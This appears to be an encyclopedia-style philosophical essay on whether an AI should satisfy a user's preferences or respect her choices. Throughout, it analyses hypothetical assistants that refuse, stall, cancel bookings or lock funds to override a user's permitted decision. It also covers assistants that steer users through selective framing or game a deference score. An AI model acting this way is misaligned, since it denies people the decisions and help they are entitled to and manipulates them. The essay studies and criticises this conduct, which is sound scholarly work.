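# Satisfying Preferences and Respecting Choices as Targets for AI Alignment

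## What is the difference between satisfying preferences and respecting choices?

AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in line with the values of the people they serve. "Values" is too vague a target to build to, so researchers have replaced it with something more definite, usually preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the dominant practice in the field and argues against it. In the one-person version of this approach, an AI is aligned with someone when it acts to satisfy her preferences as far as possible. An AI could instead respect her choices, treating her decisions about her own life as final whether or not they will turn out well for her. The two kinds of AI would usually act the same way, because people mostly choose what they prefer, but they would act differently when someone makes a choice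 that serves her preferences poorly.

Suppose Dana is 35, has no children or debts, and has saved $40,000. She tells her AI assistant, which can move her money and book her travel, to spend all of it on a year abroad. From her bank records and several years of her messages, the assistant makes a reliable prediction that by 40 she will wish she had kept the money.

A preference-satisfying AI picks the action that it expects to best satisfy Dana's preferences. It treats her instruction as evidence of those preferences, probably strong evidence, but the bank records and messages may outweigh it. In that case, the assistant might book a month instead of a year, stall, or refuse. Much depends on which of her preferences count. If the assistant serves the preferences she has tonight, it will probably make the booking. It may well not do so if it serves her considered preferences (what she would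 prefer if informed, calm and reasoning well) or her later preferences (what she will prefer at 40).

A choice-respecting AI can be just as confident that she will regret the trip, and it may well tell her so, but it books the flights if she still wants to go. The two assistants differ over what the forecast entitles them to do.

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, uses a medical version of the case to criticize the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that learn people's preferences over whole future lives and help to satisfy them. A patient turns down a treatment because she fears the pain, though the treatment would serve her overall good. Wright sees some danger that a preference-satisfying AI would conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and would force or manipulate her into it. If the patient also has strong preferences against manipulation,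 the AI would at best treat her like a child who refuses her medicine. An AI built on Kant's idea of respect for rational agency would first respect her refusal, then help her with the fear. Wright's argument is about what Russell's design implies and isn't based on a working system. Russell's machine is also designed to stay unsure about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask before acting, though how much this protects the patient depends on how sure the machine becomes.

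### Preferences, choices and paternalism

A preference is a ranking of outcomes that a person holds, whether or not she acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation. Liking travel is not a preference in this sense, but ranking a year of travel above $40,000 in the bank is. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, adds that a preference is an all-things-considered ranking, which principle, prudence and passing impulse may all influence.

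A choice is an act of deciding or instructing at a particular time, such as Dana's message to her assistant. A preference, by contrast, is satisfied when the world turns out the way the person prefers, whoever brings that about. A trip that Dana wins in a raffle satisfies her preference for travel just as much as one she books herself.

A preference can be satisfied without any choice by the person who holds it. Grill gives the example of a guest who always prefers trendy, impractical jackets, even on a hike. She arrives without outdoor clothes, and her hosts have two spare jackets, one trendy and one windproof. She regards the decision as theirs. If they lend her the trendy one, they satisfy her preference even though she has chosen nothing. Grill thinks they have some reason to do this even if it does her no good.

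A choice can also frustrate the preferences of the person who makes it. John Stuart Mill imagined a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge and cannot be warned in time. The man chooses to cross, but he does not want to fall into the river. Mill concluded that a passer-by could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires. Grill agrees that there is good reason to stop the man, but thinks that stopping him still interferes with his choice. Similarly, he thinks that if a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake, a colleague who takes it out of her hand and replaces it with hummus serves her preferences but is still a little disrespectful.

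Grill's case of the two houses is harder to dismiss than the wrap case. A buyer studies both houses in detail, finds their advantages perfectly matched, and buys one. If someone then switched the purchase to the other, this would frustrate no preference between the two houses and might even leave the buyer better off, but it would still seem quite disrespectful. If that reaction is sound, choices carry some weight even when the chooser prefers neither option.

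Deference means following a person's decision instead of one's own estimate of what is best for her. An assistant defers to Dana only if it books her trip while still thinking she is wrong. If she has persuaded it first, it books the trip because it agrees with her.

According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without her consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will improve her welfare or promote her interests, values or good. Autonomy here means roughly shaping one's own life by one's own decisions and values. An assistant that quietly freezes Dana's savings to spare her regret meets all three conditions, but one that freezes them because it suspects a thief has her phone does not, or at least not for the same reason.

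The word "values" in the last condition matters because a preference-satisfying AI may stop Dana for the sake of something she herself ranks higher, such as owning a home, rather than impose an outside standard on her. Dworkin uses the term "weak paternalism" for the view that such interference is legitimate when the means people choose are likely to defeat their own ends. Strong paternalism allows interference with the ends as well. Weak paternalism is easier to defend, but it is still paternalism. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interference with a person's decision-making that shows indifference to his values, preferences or desires.

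Anti-paternalism is the commitment not to override a person's choices about her own affairs for her own good. To override a choice is to act against it, block it, or undo it.

### Six things an AI could aim at

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, Gabriel (2020) set out six possible targets for an AI that serves one person. The table lists each target and its likely result for Dana.

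| Target | What the AI does | What happens to Dana's request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | It spends every dollar, even if that leaves her no fare home |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | It books the year she has in mind and keeps back the fare home |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour reveals she prefers | It depends on the behaviour: tonight's message, or ten years of saving |
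| Informed preferences | What she would want it to do if rational and informed | It books only if a well-informed Dana would still go |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | It weighs her security, health and friendships, whatever she wants |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines that | It depends on the principles |

A preference-satisfying AI belongs in the rows for revealed and informed preferences, and a choice-respecting AI belongs mostly in the row for expressed intentions. Following instructions literally isn't enough, because respecting Dana's choice requires understanding what she decided as well as what her words literally mean. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for, which wasn't what he intended. Gabriel gives the modern example of an artificial agent trained to score points in a boat-racing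 game, which scored well by circling endlessly and never finished the race.

Gabriel does not stop at intentions because people can form intentions that are irrational, misinformed or harmful. He finds revealed preferences no safer. People want things that hurt them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply. They also have preferences about how others should live. And people who have had little learn to want little, so an AI that satisfied their preferences would help keep them where they are. Using informed preferences removes some of these errors, but someone has to decide how to filter the preferences, and a fully informed person could still want almost anything. People disagree about interests less than one might expect, since most accept that health, security and relationships are parts of a good life. But even if something is in a person's interest,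 it doesn't follow that they ought to do it or are entitled to.

With each row from instructions to interests, the AI makes more of the judgments itself. An AI that follows instructions needs Dana to tell it what to do, while one that serves her interests could in principle run her finances without hearing from her at all. The last row can return authority to her, as in Gabriel's example of Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An AI that respects choices needs some principle like this, because Dana's instruction cannot by itself establish which affairs are hers to decide.

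### Reading preferences off choices

The revealed-preference row hides the difference between the two targets. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice and drop any reference to mental states. In the simplest version, write C(B) for the options a person picks from a menu B. Then

X is at least as good as Y for her if and only if X is in C(B) for some menu B that contains Y.

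Dana can choose a year of travel or $40,000 in the bank. She picks travel, so on this definition travel is at least as good for her as the money. She also cannot choose against her preferences, because preferring an option here just means choosing it. An AI that satisfied her revealed preferences, read in this strict way from tonight's message alone, would do what she said.

Many philosophers reject defining preferences in terms of choices because preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. People can prefer one lottery prize to another even though they cannot choose which to win. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and takes nothing out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Because she picks nothing over the apple in one case and the apple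 over nothing in the other, the definition implies that she is indifferent between having the apple and having nothing, even though she wants the apple.

AI researchers use a looser version. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches behaviour and infers a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain it. Because people make mistakes, the usual model allows for noise:

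P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, her chance of error approaches zero. At values in between, she sometimes picks the option that is worse by her own preferences. Samuelson's definition made preference and choice the same, but this model separates them, so the AI can now conclude that Dana has made a mistake. Her message gives it one noisy piece of evidence about U, while her ten years of careful saving give it many more.

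That conclusion deserves less trust than the formula suggests. Gabriel points out that any observed behaviour would be optimal under many different reward functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more formal version of this worry by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who argue that even preferring simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. The data alone therefore do not show that Dana has made a mistake. The judgement about her trip also depends on a theory of how people err, which the assistant's designers supply.

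Chatbot training has the same ambiguity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones these people pick. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this practice to revealed preference theory. A rater's pick shows which answer she preferred, but not whether she liked the result it would bring about or liked that the assistant went along with the user's decision. A model trained on these picks could learn to satisfy preferences, to respect choices, or to do some mix of the two that nobody specified.

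### Four ways to act on a disagreement

An assistant that disagrees with Dana can advise her instead of locking her account. It can give her the forecast and the evidence for it, then do as she decides. Either kind of AI might do this. Dworkin holds that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with the smoker's liberty or autonomy. Stating the forecast plainly seems no different, though repeating it ten times might interfere with Dana's.

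The assistant can steer the person's choice without removing any option, for example by listing a one-month trip first or opening the conversation with the price of a flat. Small changes like these affect what people choose. People are more likely to accept an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, though the two statements are equivalent. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argued for using such "nudges" in public policy, say that nudges leave people free while helping them towards their own goals. Critics reply that many nudges go unnoticed and exploit faulty reasoning. The most extreme form of steering is the well-meant lie.

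Steering deserves particular suspicion in an AI because the record will still show the AI doing what the person chose. *Consent across power differentials* argues that when one party has a lot of control over another, it can manipulate any indicator of whether it respects her wishes, even inadvertently. Suppose Dana's assistant earns a score for how often it carries out her decisions. It can raise the score by deferring to her, or by influencing her until she makes the decision it was aiming for. Wright's patient faces the same problem when the AI soothes her fear only so that she will take the treatment without protest.

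The assistant can also decline to help. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, distinguishes this from obstruction with two cases. Fatima loves loud concerts, which are destroying her hearing, and she ignores her doctors. In the first case, her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she cannot get to a concert. In the second, she can get there only in Rob's car, which she would take with or without permission, and he hides his own keys. Rob violates none of Fatima's property rights in the second case, yet many people would still call him paternalistic. Seanna Shiffrin's definition of paternalism seems to cover him too, since it includes both acts and omissions that substitute one's own judgment for another person's in matters within that person's control. Groll argues that Rob wrongs Fatima in both cases, because a competent adult has the right to be the only one who acts solely or overridingly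 for her own good.

Whether a refusal overrides Dana's choice depends partly on her alternatives. If she can book the flights on a website, she loses an afternoon, but if only the assistant can access her accounts, its refusal prevents the trip. The assistant also probably has nothing of its own to withhold, as Rob has his keys. It works for Dana, on her accounts and with her money, so refusing to help her looks more like hiding her keys than like Rob withholding his.

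Last, the AI can act against Dana's choice by cancelling flights she has booked or moving the money where she cannot reach it. A preference-satisfying AI has no reason in principle to treat this as a different kind of act from giving advice. It compares the expected results of all four options, so it may favor cancelling her flights if advice would fail and cancelling would work. A choice-respecting AI may advise Dana but may not act against her for her own good. Whether it may steer her or refuse to help is less clear, and its designers would have to decide.

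### Where the two targets agree

Much of this would not matter if people always chose what they preferred. Grill names three assumptions that liberal writers often make, which together imply that a person's choice, preference and will coincide: she knows the relevant facts (information), her preferences are stable and fit together (coherence), and she acts on them (efficacy). If Dana knows what she will give up for the year, will rank it the same way at 40, and is not acting on a whim she rejects even as she types, then an AI that satisfies her preferences and an AI that respects her choice should both book the flights.

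The preference-satisfying AI must also be right about Dana, since if it misreads a well-judged decision, it will still interfere. Ties remain an exception, as with the two houses. If Dana is fully informed and consistent but indifferent between two itineraries, her preferences give the AI no reason to keep the one she picked.

Grill thinks none of the three assumptions is realistic, and Dana's case violates at least one of them, since her ranking will change. A preference-satisfying AI may still have reasons to leave her alone. Dana very likely prefers to run her own life, and that preference counts along with the rest. Dworkin observes that if a person's good includes making her own decisions, then whether interference leaves her better off is no longer a purely empirical question. A defender of the preference target can therefore hope to derive anti-paternalism from people's preferences,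 without adding it as a separate commitment. Grill doubts that preferences against interference are the source of our reason to respect choices. On his view, overturning someone's purchase of a house is disrespectful even if she would not have minded, though less so than if she had. Also, if Dana's wish to decide for herself is one preference weighed against others, a bad enough forecast will outweigh it, whereas a commitment to anti-paternalism is supposed to hold even then. It remains open whether such a commitment can be derived from the aim of satisfying her preferences or has to be added by the people who build the assistant.

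## Why would an AI serving considered preferences override a choice?

Few defenders of preference satisfaction want an AI to serve every preference a person acts on, because people who choose in haste or on false beliefs get less of what they care about. Suppose Dana wants a year abroad partly because she believes her employer will hold her job, but her assistant has read the staff handbook and knows that the firm holds jobs for three months at most. The assistant would serve her badly if it booked twelve months of travel without mentioning this. Defenders therefore idealise her preferences, counting only her considered ones. But an assistant with this target should follow its own estimate of her considered preferences when that estimate conflicts with her instruction, and so override her choice.

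### Manifest and true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi gave the reasons for idealising preferences in a 1977 paper, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). A person's manifest preferences are the ones he shows in his behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. His true preferences are the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi thought morality should promote the satisfaction of true preferences. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* keeps the distinction but calls the two kinds "actual" and "informed" preferences.

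Harsanyi wanted to hold on to two ideas that seem to conflict. The first, which he called preference autonomy, was that the ultimate test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. The second was that some wants are irrational, and that it would be absurd to have as strong a duty to help with those as with reasonable ones. Earlier utilitarians could separate irrational wants from reasonable ones by an outside standard, such as whether the thing wanted would really bring pleasure. Harsanyi had rejected those standards, so he needed to draw the line using only the person's own preferences. He argued that when we call something a man wants "bad for him", we can only mean that it conflicts with what the man himself prefers at some deeper level.

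Read this way, correcting Dana respects her, because the standard is hers. But Harsanyi's theory placed three limits on using that standard. He was writing about which wants we must help people satisfy, and declining to help someone satisfy a foolish want is different from stopping them. He was also a rule utilitarian, meaning that he judged general rules, not individual acts, by their results, and he expected the best rules to protect people's rights in all but very rare cases. And he admitted that we often lack reliable information about other people's manifest preferences, and even more so about their true ones. An AI that scores each action by how well it satisfies someone's true preferences is not bound by the first two limits, and its designers may hope that it has enough information to ignore the third.

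Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even those a person would still hold with full information and careful thought. He may well be right, but his reason comes from his view of morality, so even in his theory a person's own preferences do not alone determine which ones count.

### The man who asks for the wrong box

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for the goal of a superintelligent AI, draws a similar distinction. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Fred who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there. You know it is in box B, so simply handing him box A doesn't help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

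You could act on that by advising Fred to ask for B, opening both boxes so he can look, handing him B, destroying A, quietly moving the diamond into A, or letting him lose so that he chooses more carefully next time. Fred's volition does not determine which of these is best. If you open the boxes, he gets the diamond by his own choice. Moving the diamond into A also gets it to him and technically honours his request, but he never learns that he was wrong or that you intervened.

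Fred is missing one fact, but Yudkowsky's full proposal would correct much more than that. It would have an AI act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In a later example, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read his mind would find that he hates Steve, that his stated reason is a rationalisation, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Few people will object to that verdict about murder, but the method now corrects Fred's motives and not just his beliefs, and it could be used on ordinary decisions too.

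Yudkowsky saw the danger and offered a rough measure of how far an extrapolated preference is from the person's current one. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would find it obvious only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. He thought a human helper should act only on short-distance extrapolations, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of running other people's lives "for their own good". He also thought the helper should accept the person's decision if she has heard the argument and still disagrees.

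Yudkowsky did not apply the same rule to a superintelligent AI. If Fred orders a genie to stop arguing and grant a wish that will kill him, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between a genie that obeys and a bullet. He also wanted the extrapolated selves to have more power to forbid than to command. He thought an incomprehensible recommendation to take some positive action should carry little weight, but a warning that people will predictably regret an action should carry a lot. This makes the AI cautious about remaking the world, but when a person has just made an unusual decision, a veto becomes the easiest response for the AI to justify.

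Yudkowsky's proposal concerns humanity as a whole, and he called his measures ad hoc. He wanted the AI to leave matters open where people's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or contradict each other. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reproduces his clarification that an AI applied to a single person should act only on the coherent parts of what it finds.

### From a choice to an override

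Going from Dana's instruction to an act against it takes four steps.

1. The assistant observes her choice: she tells it to book a year of travel.
2. It attributes the choice to an error, such as a false belief about her job, or to a state such as exhaustion after a bad week at work.
3. It infers what she would prefer without the error, perhaps a three-month trip.
4. It acts on that preference by booking three months, or by holding back the money for the other nine.

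The last step needs some confidence, and a simple calculation shows how much. Let p be the probability that the assistant has inferred her considered preference correctly. Let G be what she gains if it overrides her and is right, and L what she loses if it overrides her and is wrong, both measured against doing as she asked. If these are the only two options, an AI that maximises expected satisfaction overrides her when

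p · G > (1 − p) · L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

If a mistaken override would hurt Dana as much as a correct one would help her, the assistant needs to be more than 50% sure that overriding is correct. If it would hurt her nine times as much, the assistant needs to be more than 90% sure. Her choice matters here only as evidence about p, and gives the assistant no further reason to defer to her.

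Telling people what they are missing is usually better than overriding their choice. It takes little effort, and their answer is good evidence of what they prefer once informed. Fred will ask for box B if he hears where the diamond is, and Dana may shorten her trip if she hears about the three-month limit. So an AI serving considered preferences will mostly override people when it cannot reach them in time, when they will not listen, or when they listen, understand and choose the same thing anyway. The two targets differ most clearly in the last case. A choice-respecting AI takes Dana's second answer as final, while a preference-satisfying AI may take it as another symptom of exhaustion, since exhausted people do brush off good arguments.

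At the first step, Dana's "preference" is something she can report, and most people would take her word for it. By the third step, the word refers to the output of a model, which the assistant may claim to know better than she does. The authority to say what she prefers has passed to the assistant, and ultimately to the people who decided what counts as an error and what counts as a calm state of mind. Yudkowsky himself points out that a label guarantees nothing, since someone could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves.

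### The frightened patient and the confused golem

Wright's patient, who refuses treatment for fear of pain, is harder to help than Fred because she has no false belief to correct. She already knows that the treatment is good for her overall. On Wright's reading, an economist's model can explain the refusal only as a mistake that better information would fix. Kantians find it more plausible that she is being irrational, since she knows what she ought to do but gives in to fear, as people often do.

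Harsanyi could agree that the patient is irrational, because his definition allows for strong emotions that get in the way of rational choice. But agreeing makes the problem worse, because it completes the second and third steps. Her fear explains the refusal, without the fear she would prefer treatment, and telling her more will not change anything. The AI can then only do nothing, try to reduce her fear, or treat her against her will. Wright's Kantian AI can respect the refusal because it does not assume that, by wanting to be happy, she has willed the treatment that would serve her happiness.

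Much depends on whether the patient's fear is an error. A patient who is only frightened of the needle and would be glad to have had the treatment is a reasonable candidate for correction. Another patient may have been through the treatment before, remember it accurately, and rank avoiding it above some extra years of life. Both are afraid and both refuse, so to tell them apart the AI needs a theory of which feelings distort a person's preferences and which are part of those preferences.

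Two thought experiments from discussions of AI alignment extend this point. In the first, a golem suffers terribly at every moment but says it wants to go on living. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering would kill it. Someone who cares about satisfying preferences would let it live, which protects the golem from other people's views about its welfare. In the second, the golem hates every moment and would prefer to die, but it cannot admit this to itself and believes that it loves life. With enough thought it might discover the truth, but not for a long time.

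An AI serving the second golem's considered preferences has a reason to kill it now. That reason grows stronger the longer the golem would take to work out what it wants, since the golem would be suffering all that time. An AI that respects the golem's choices would leave it alone. The AI might talk with the golem about what it wants, but would not set out to convince the golem that it wants to die.

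The second case is persuasive only because we know the golem's underlying preference from the story. Nobody who met the two golems would know it, since both suffer and both say they want to live. Anyone who killed the second and spared the first would be relying on a theory of hidden preference that only the golem they killed could have confirmed.

### Is there a preference underneath?

So far the difficulty has been finding out what a person would prefer if she made no errors, but economists have argued about whether such preferences always exist. The debate grew out of experiments in which people's choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the standard response, which is to treat these inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on without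 them.

In one of their examples, researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked what they would sell it for. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. It seems irrational for the time of day to affect the choice of next week's snack, but that doesn't tell anyone whether a worker really prefers an apple or a chocolate bar.

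Infante and colleagues test the idea of a hidden preference with a character called SuperReasoner. He has perfect attention, memory, intelligence and self-control, and knows every published fact, but is otherwise exactly like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. If the health benefits of the fruit and the pleasure of the cake don't settle which is better all things considered, SuperReasoner still feels Joe's pull towards whatever is in front, and Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following it. He could force himself to adopt a fixed ranking for consistency, but he would have made that ranking up, and it would be Joe's only in a very thin sense.

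They argue that the reconstruction method assumes an inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent chooser whose decisions are distorted by faulty psychology. Nobody has explained the psychology of this agent or shown why its preferences should be complete.

One method for doctors uses a formula to correct a patient's preferences. Suppose a patient is unconscious, and the doctor has only her earlier, inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The method fits a model to her answers in which an outcome with probability p gets a distorted weight w(p), and losses count for more than equal gains. It then replaces w(p) with p, removes the extra weight on losses, and picks the treatment that the corrected model favours. This assumes that the differences between the two models are the patient's errors.

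Infante and colleagues reply with a pair of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take $500,000 for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10% chance of $2,500,000 over an 11% chance of $500,000. Write u for the value of each prize and set the value of nothing to zero. Taking 0.89 · u($500,000) from both sides of the first comparison, the two choices imply

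0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000) and 0.10 · u($2,500,000) > 0.11 · u($500,000).

No values of u satisfy both, so these people break the rules of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The doctor's method would treat them as though they had the probabilities wrong, but they have just been told the probabilities and could repeat them if asked. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which of the two choices they should give up. The statistician Leonard Savage made both choices, then reversed one after thinking the problem through in a different form. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

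They would accept the doctor's formula if doctors described it as a way to tidy up messy data for someone who has to decide. An unconscious patient may need a decision made for her in this way. Claiming to have discovered what a patient wants does more harm when she is awake and disagrees.

Dana's assistant faces this problem in practice because it has to list flights in some order. If the order changes what she picks, she may have no preference independent of the order that the assistant could consult. Thoma (2020), discussing a later book by Sugden, finds the critique powerful and asks how welfare economics can remain anti-paternalist if people's choices don't fit a single ranking. One answer, from Infante and colleagues, is to stop looking for preferences underlying the choices. People who know that their choices shift with context may still want those who act for them to respect those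 choices.

### Replies that correct less

The critique has not persuaded everyone. The philosopher Daniel Hausman responded to it. Infante and colleagues had named him as a supporter of the reconstruction method, but in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a defence based on structural rationality, which depends on whether a person's attitudes fit together, not on how she reasoned her way to them. This defence does not require a reasoner inside Joe. It is less clear that it helps an AI with the mug, because changing either valuation would make the two consistent.

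Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take a different route. They judge welfare from choices without asking what lies behind them, and they accept that the answer will sometimes be unclear. Let X be a menu, d the circumstances that should not matter (such as the order of the options), C(X, d) the options a person is willing to pick, and G the set of situations that count as evidence. Then x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

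y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in G where both x and y are available.

A person with both of the median mug valuations would take the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug, whether or not she already owned it, so the criterion ranks both pairs. She would keep a mug she owned rather than take $5, but would take $5 over a mug she didn't own, so the criterion ranks neither above the other. It never ranks another available option above what a person chooses in a situation that counts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property makes finer distinctions. An AI that overrode people only when P* ranked another available option above their choice would therefore never overrule a choice made within G.

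The result then depends on which situations G leaves out. Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out those in which people misunderstand their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know that traffic comes from the right. On this definition, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options when she made it and her choices in clearer conditions contradict it. The definition places the error in her understanding of the options rather than in how she chose given that understanding.

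The proposal gives sensible answers in most of the cases so far. Fred's request for box A does not count, because he is wrong about what is in it. Dana's booking does not count either, if it depended on her keeping her job. The golem has chosen life every time, so nothing favours killing it. Even if we include the choice it would make after years of reflection, that choice would conflict with the others, not override them. The refusal of the patient who fears pain still counts if she expects the right amount of it. If she greatly overestimates the pain, her refusal may not count, because Bernheim and Rangel treat wrong forecasts of consequences as misunderstandings.

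The restriction starts to weaken once a wrong forecast is a reason to discount a choice, because almost any decision someone regrets involves a wrong forecast of something. Bernheim and Rangel would also discount choices that addicts make in the presence of drug cues, because they think the brain's forecasting system malfunctions there. For young children and people with dementia, they would replace most choices with proxies, such as the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound. These may be good judgments, but someone other than the chooser makes them, and an AI with an elaborate theory of human forecasting errors could make many such judgments.

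A firmer version corrects only plain factual errors. Infante and colleagues accept that such errors exist. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a customer on the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, and we can say so without a theory of her inner self. An AI that followed this rule would mostly give people information. It would act against their instructions only when it could not warn them in time, as in Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge.

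The aim of satisfying considered preferences gives an AI no reason to discount only choices based on false beliefs. Harsanyi's reasons for discounting those choices apply just as well to choices made carelessly or in a panic. Designers could limit the AI to correcting for false beliefs because anything further is guesswork, but that reason weakens as models of people get better. They could also set that limit because what a person makes of the facts is up to her. That reason would hold even if the AI had a perfect model of her, but it is a form of anti-paternalism that does not follow from the aim of satisfying her preferences.

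### Steering people towards what they would want

An AI might avoid overriding people's choices by changing their minds first. If it predicts that Dana would, on reflection, prefer a shorter trip, it can try to get her to prefer one now, then carry out her new instruction. The economist's and the philosopher's complaints about acting against her choice would then seem not to apply.

In a paper on nudging that Infante and colleagues discuss, Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch object to how the change comes about. Rational persuasion preserves autonomy, by which they mean a person's control over her own evaluations and choices. When someone uses flaws in her decision-making to get her to pick an option, her action reflects his tactics as well as her own judgment. Infante and colleagues suspect that this contrast brings back the inner rational agent, since it seems to assume a self that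 only reasons can properly move. A more modest version of the distinction may survive. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish persuasion from manipulation partly by what the person can understand afterwards. Someone persuaded by open argument knows how and why her view changed and endorses the new one, while someone manipulated feels "played", if she notices at all. They add that there may be no clear line between the two, for instance when a speaker picks which true facts to mention.

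A language model has many opportunities for that kind of selection. It can hold back a consideration until it will be most persuasive, and adjust its framing to what it knows about the listener. An assistant that expects a well-informed Dana to choose the shorter trip could tell her only true things and still make sure that she chooses it.

An assistant that aims at a predicted preference also weakens its evidence for that preference. If Dana changes her mind after a week of facts the assistant has selected, her agreement is evidence of her considered preference only if she could have considered the matter and disagreed. The harder the assistant works to bring about the answer it predicted, the less chance she has to disagree.

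## Why would an AI serving later preferences override a present choice?

Suppose the assistant can find nothing wrong with Dana's decision. She knows her employer won't hold the job, she isn't exhausted, and she has thought about the trip for months. The forecast is still that at 40 she will rank having the $40,000 above having travelled. An AI that serves her preferences over her whole life has to weigh that later ranking against tonight's, and it may then stop her without finding any mistake in her thinking.

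### Does the present get a special say?

The goal "satisfy Dana's preferences as far as possible" does not specify when she holds those preferences. It covers both the ones she has tonight and the ones she will have at 40. A maximiser with this goal has no built-in reason to favour tonight's preferences, so anyone who wants it to do so has to supply one.

The philosopher R. M. Hare didn't think present preferences should count for more than later ones. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he sorted preferences by when someone holds them and what time they are about. Dana has now-for-now preferences about tonight. At 40 she will have then-for-then preferences about being 40. She also has now-for-then preferences, held tonight, about how things should go when she is 40. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes Hare's requirement of prudence that we should always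 have an overriding preference now for maximising the satisfaction of our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences.

Hare's requirement leaves out now-for-then preferences, and Dana's instruction partly expresses one. She wants to see Lisbon and Hanoi, a trip that will be over within a year. But she also accepts, on behalf of her 40-year-old self, that there will be no deposit for a flat, and the requirement gives that acceptance no weight against what she will actually want at 40. It also leaves out her later preferences about earlier times. If at 40 she disapproves of having gone, quite apart from missing the money, an AI following Hare would ignore that disapproval and count only her wish for the savings.

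Hajdin thinks the requirement can easily look ad hoc, since Hare brings it in to neutralise preferences that would otherwise cause problems for his theory. One could instead dismiss genuine now-for-then preferences as ill-formed, and Hajdin notes that one could soften this by arguing that they are extremely rare. But they don't seem rare, since anyone who takes a vow or signs a pledge appears to have one.

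Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives Dana an answer to Hare. Under what Parfit called the self-interest theory, she should do whatever is best for her over her whole life, even if it conflicts with what she wants now. Under the present-aim theory, she should do what best serves her current aims. Parfit thought the self-interest theory was difficult to defend because it lets Dana favour herself over a stranger but doesn't let her favour tonight over 2031. If her reasons can depend on whose life is affected, it is hard to see why they can't also depend on when it is affected.

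*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites Parfit's doubt that anyone could assess a life timelessly, since every assessment is made at some particular time. Dana always judges her life from some point within it. Her assistant isn't living that life, so its designers can make it neutral between her ages in a way she never could be, but that doesn't mean she would want such an assistant.

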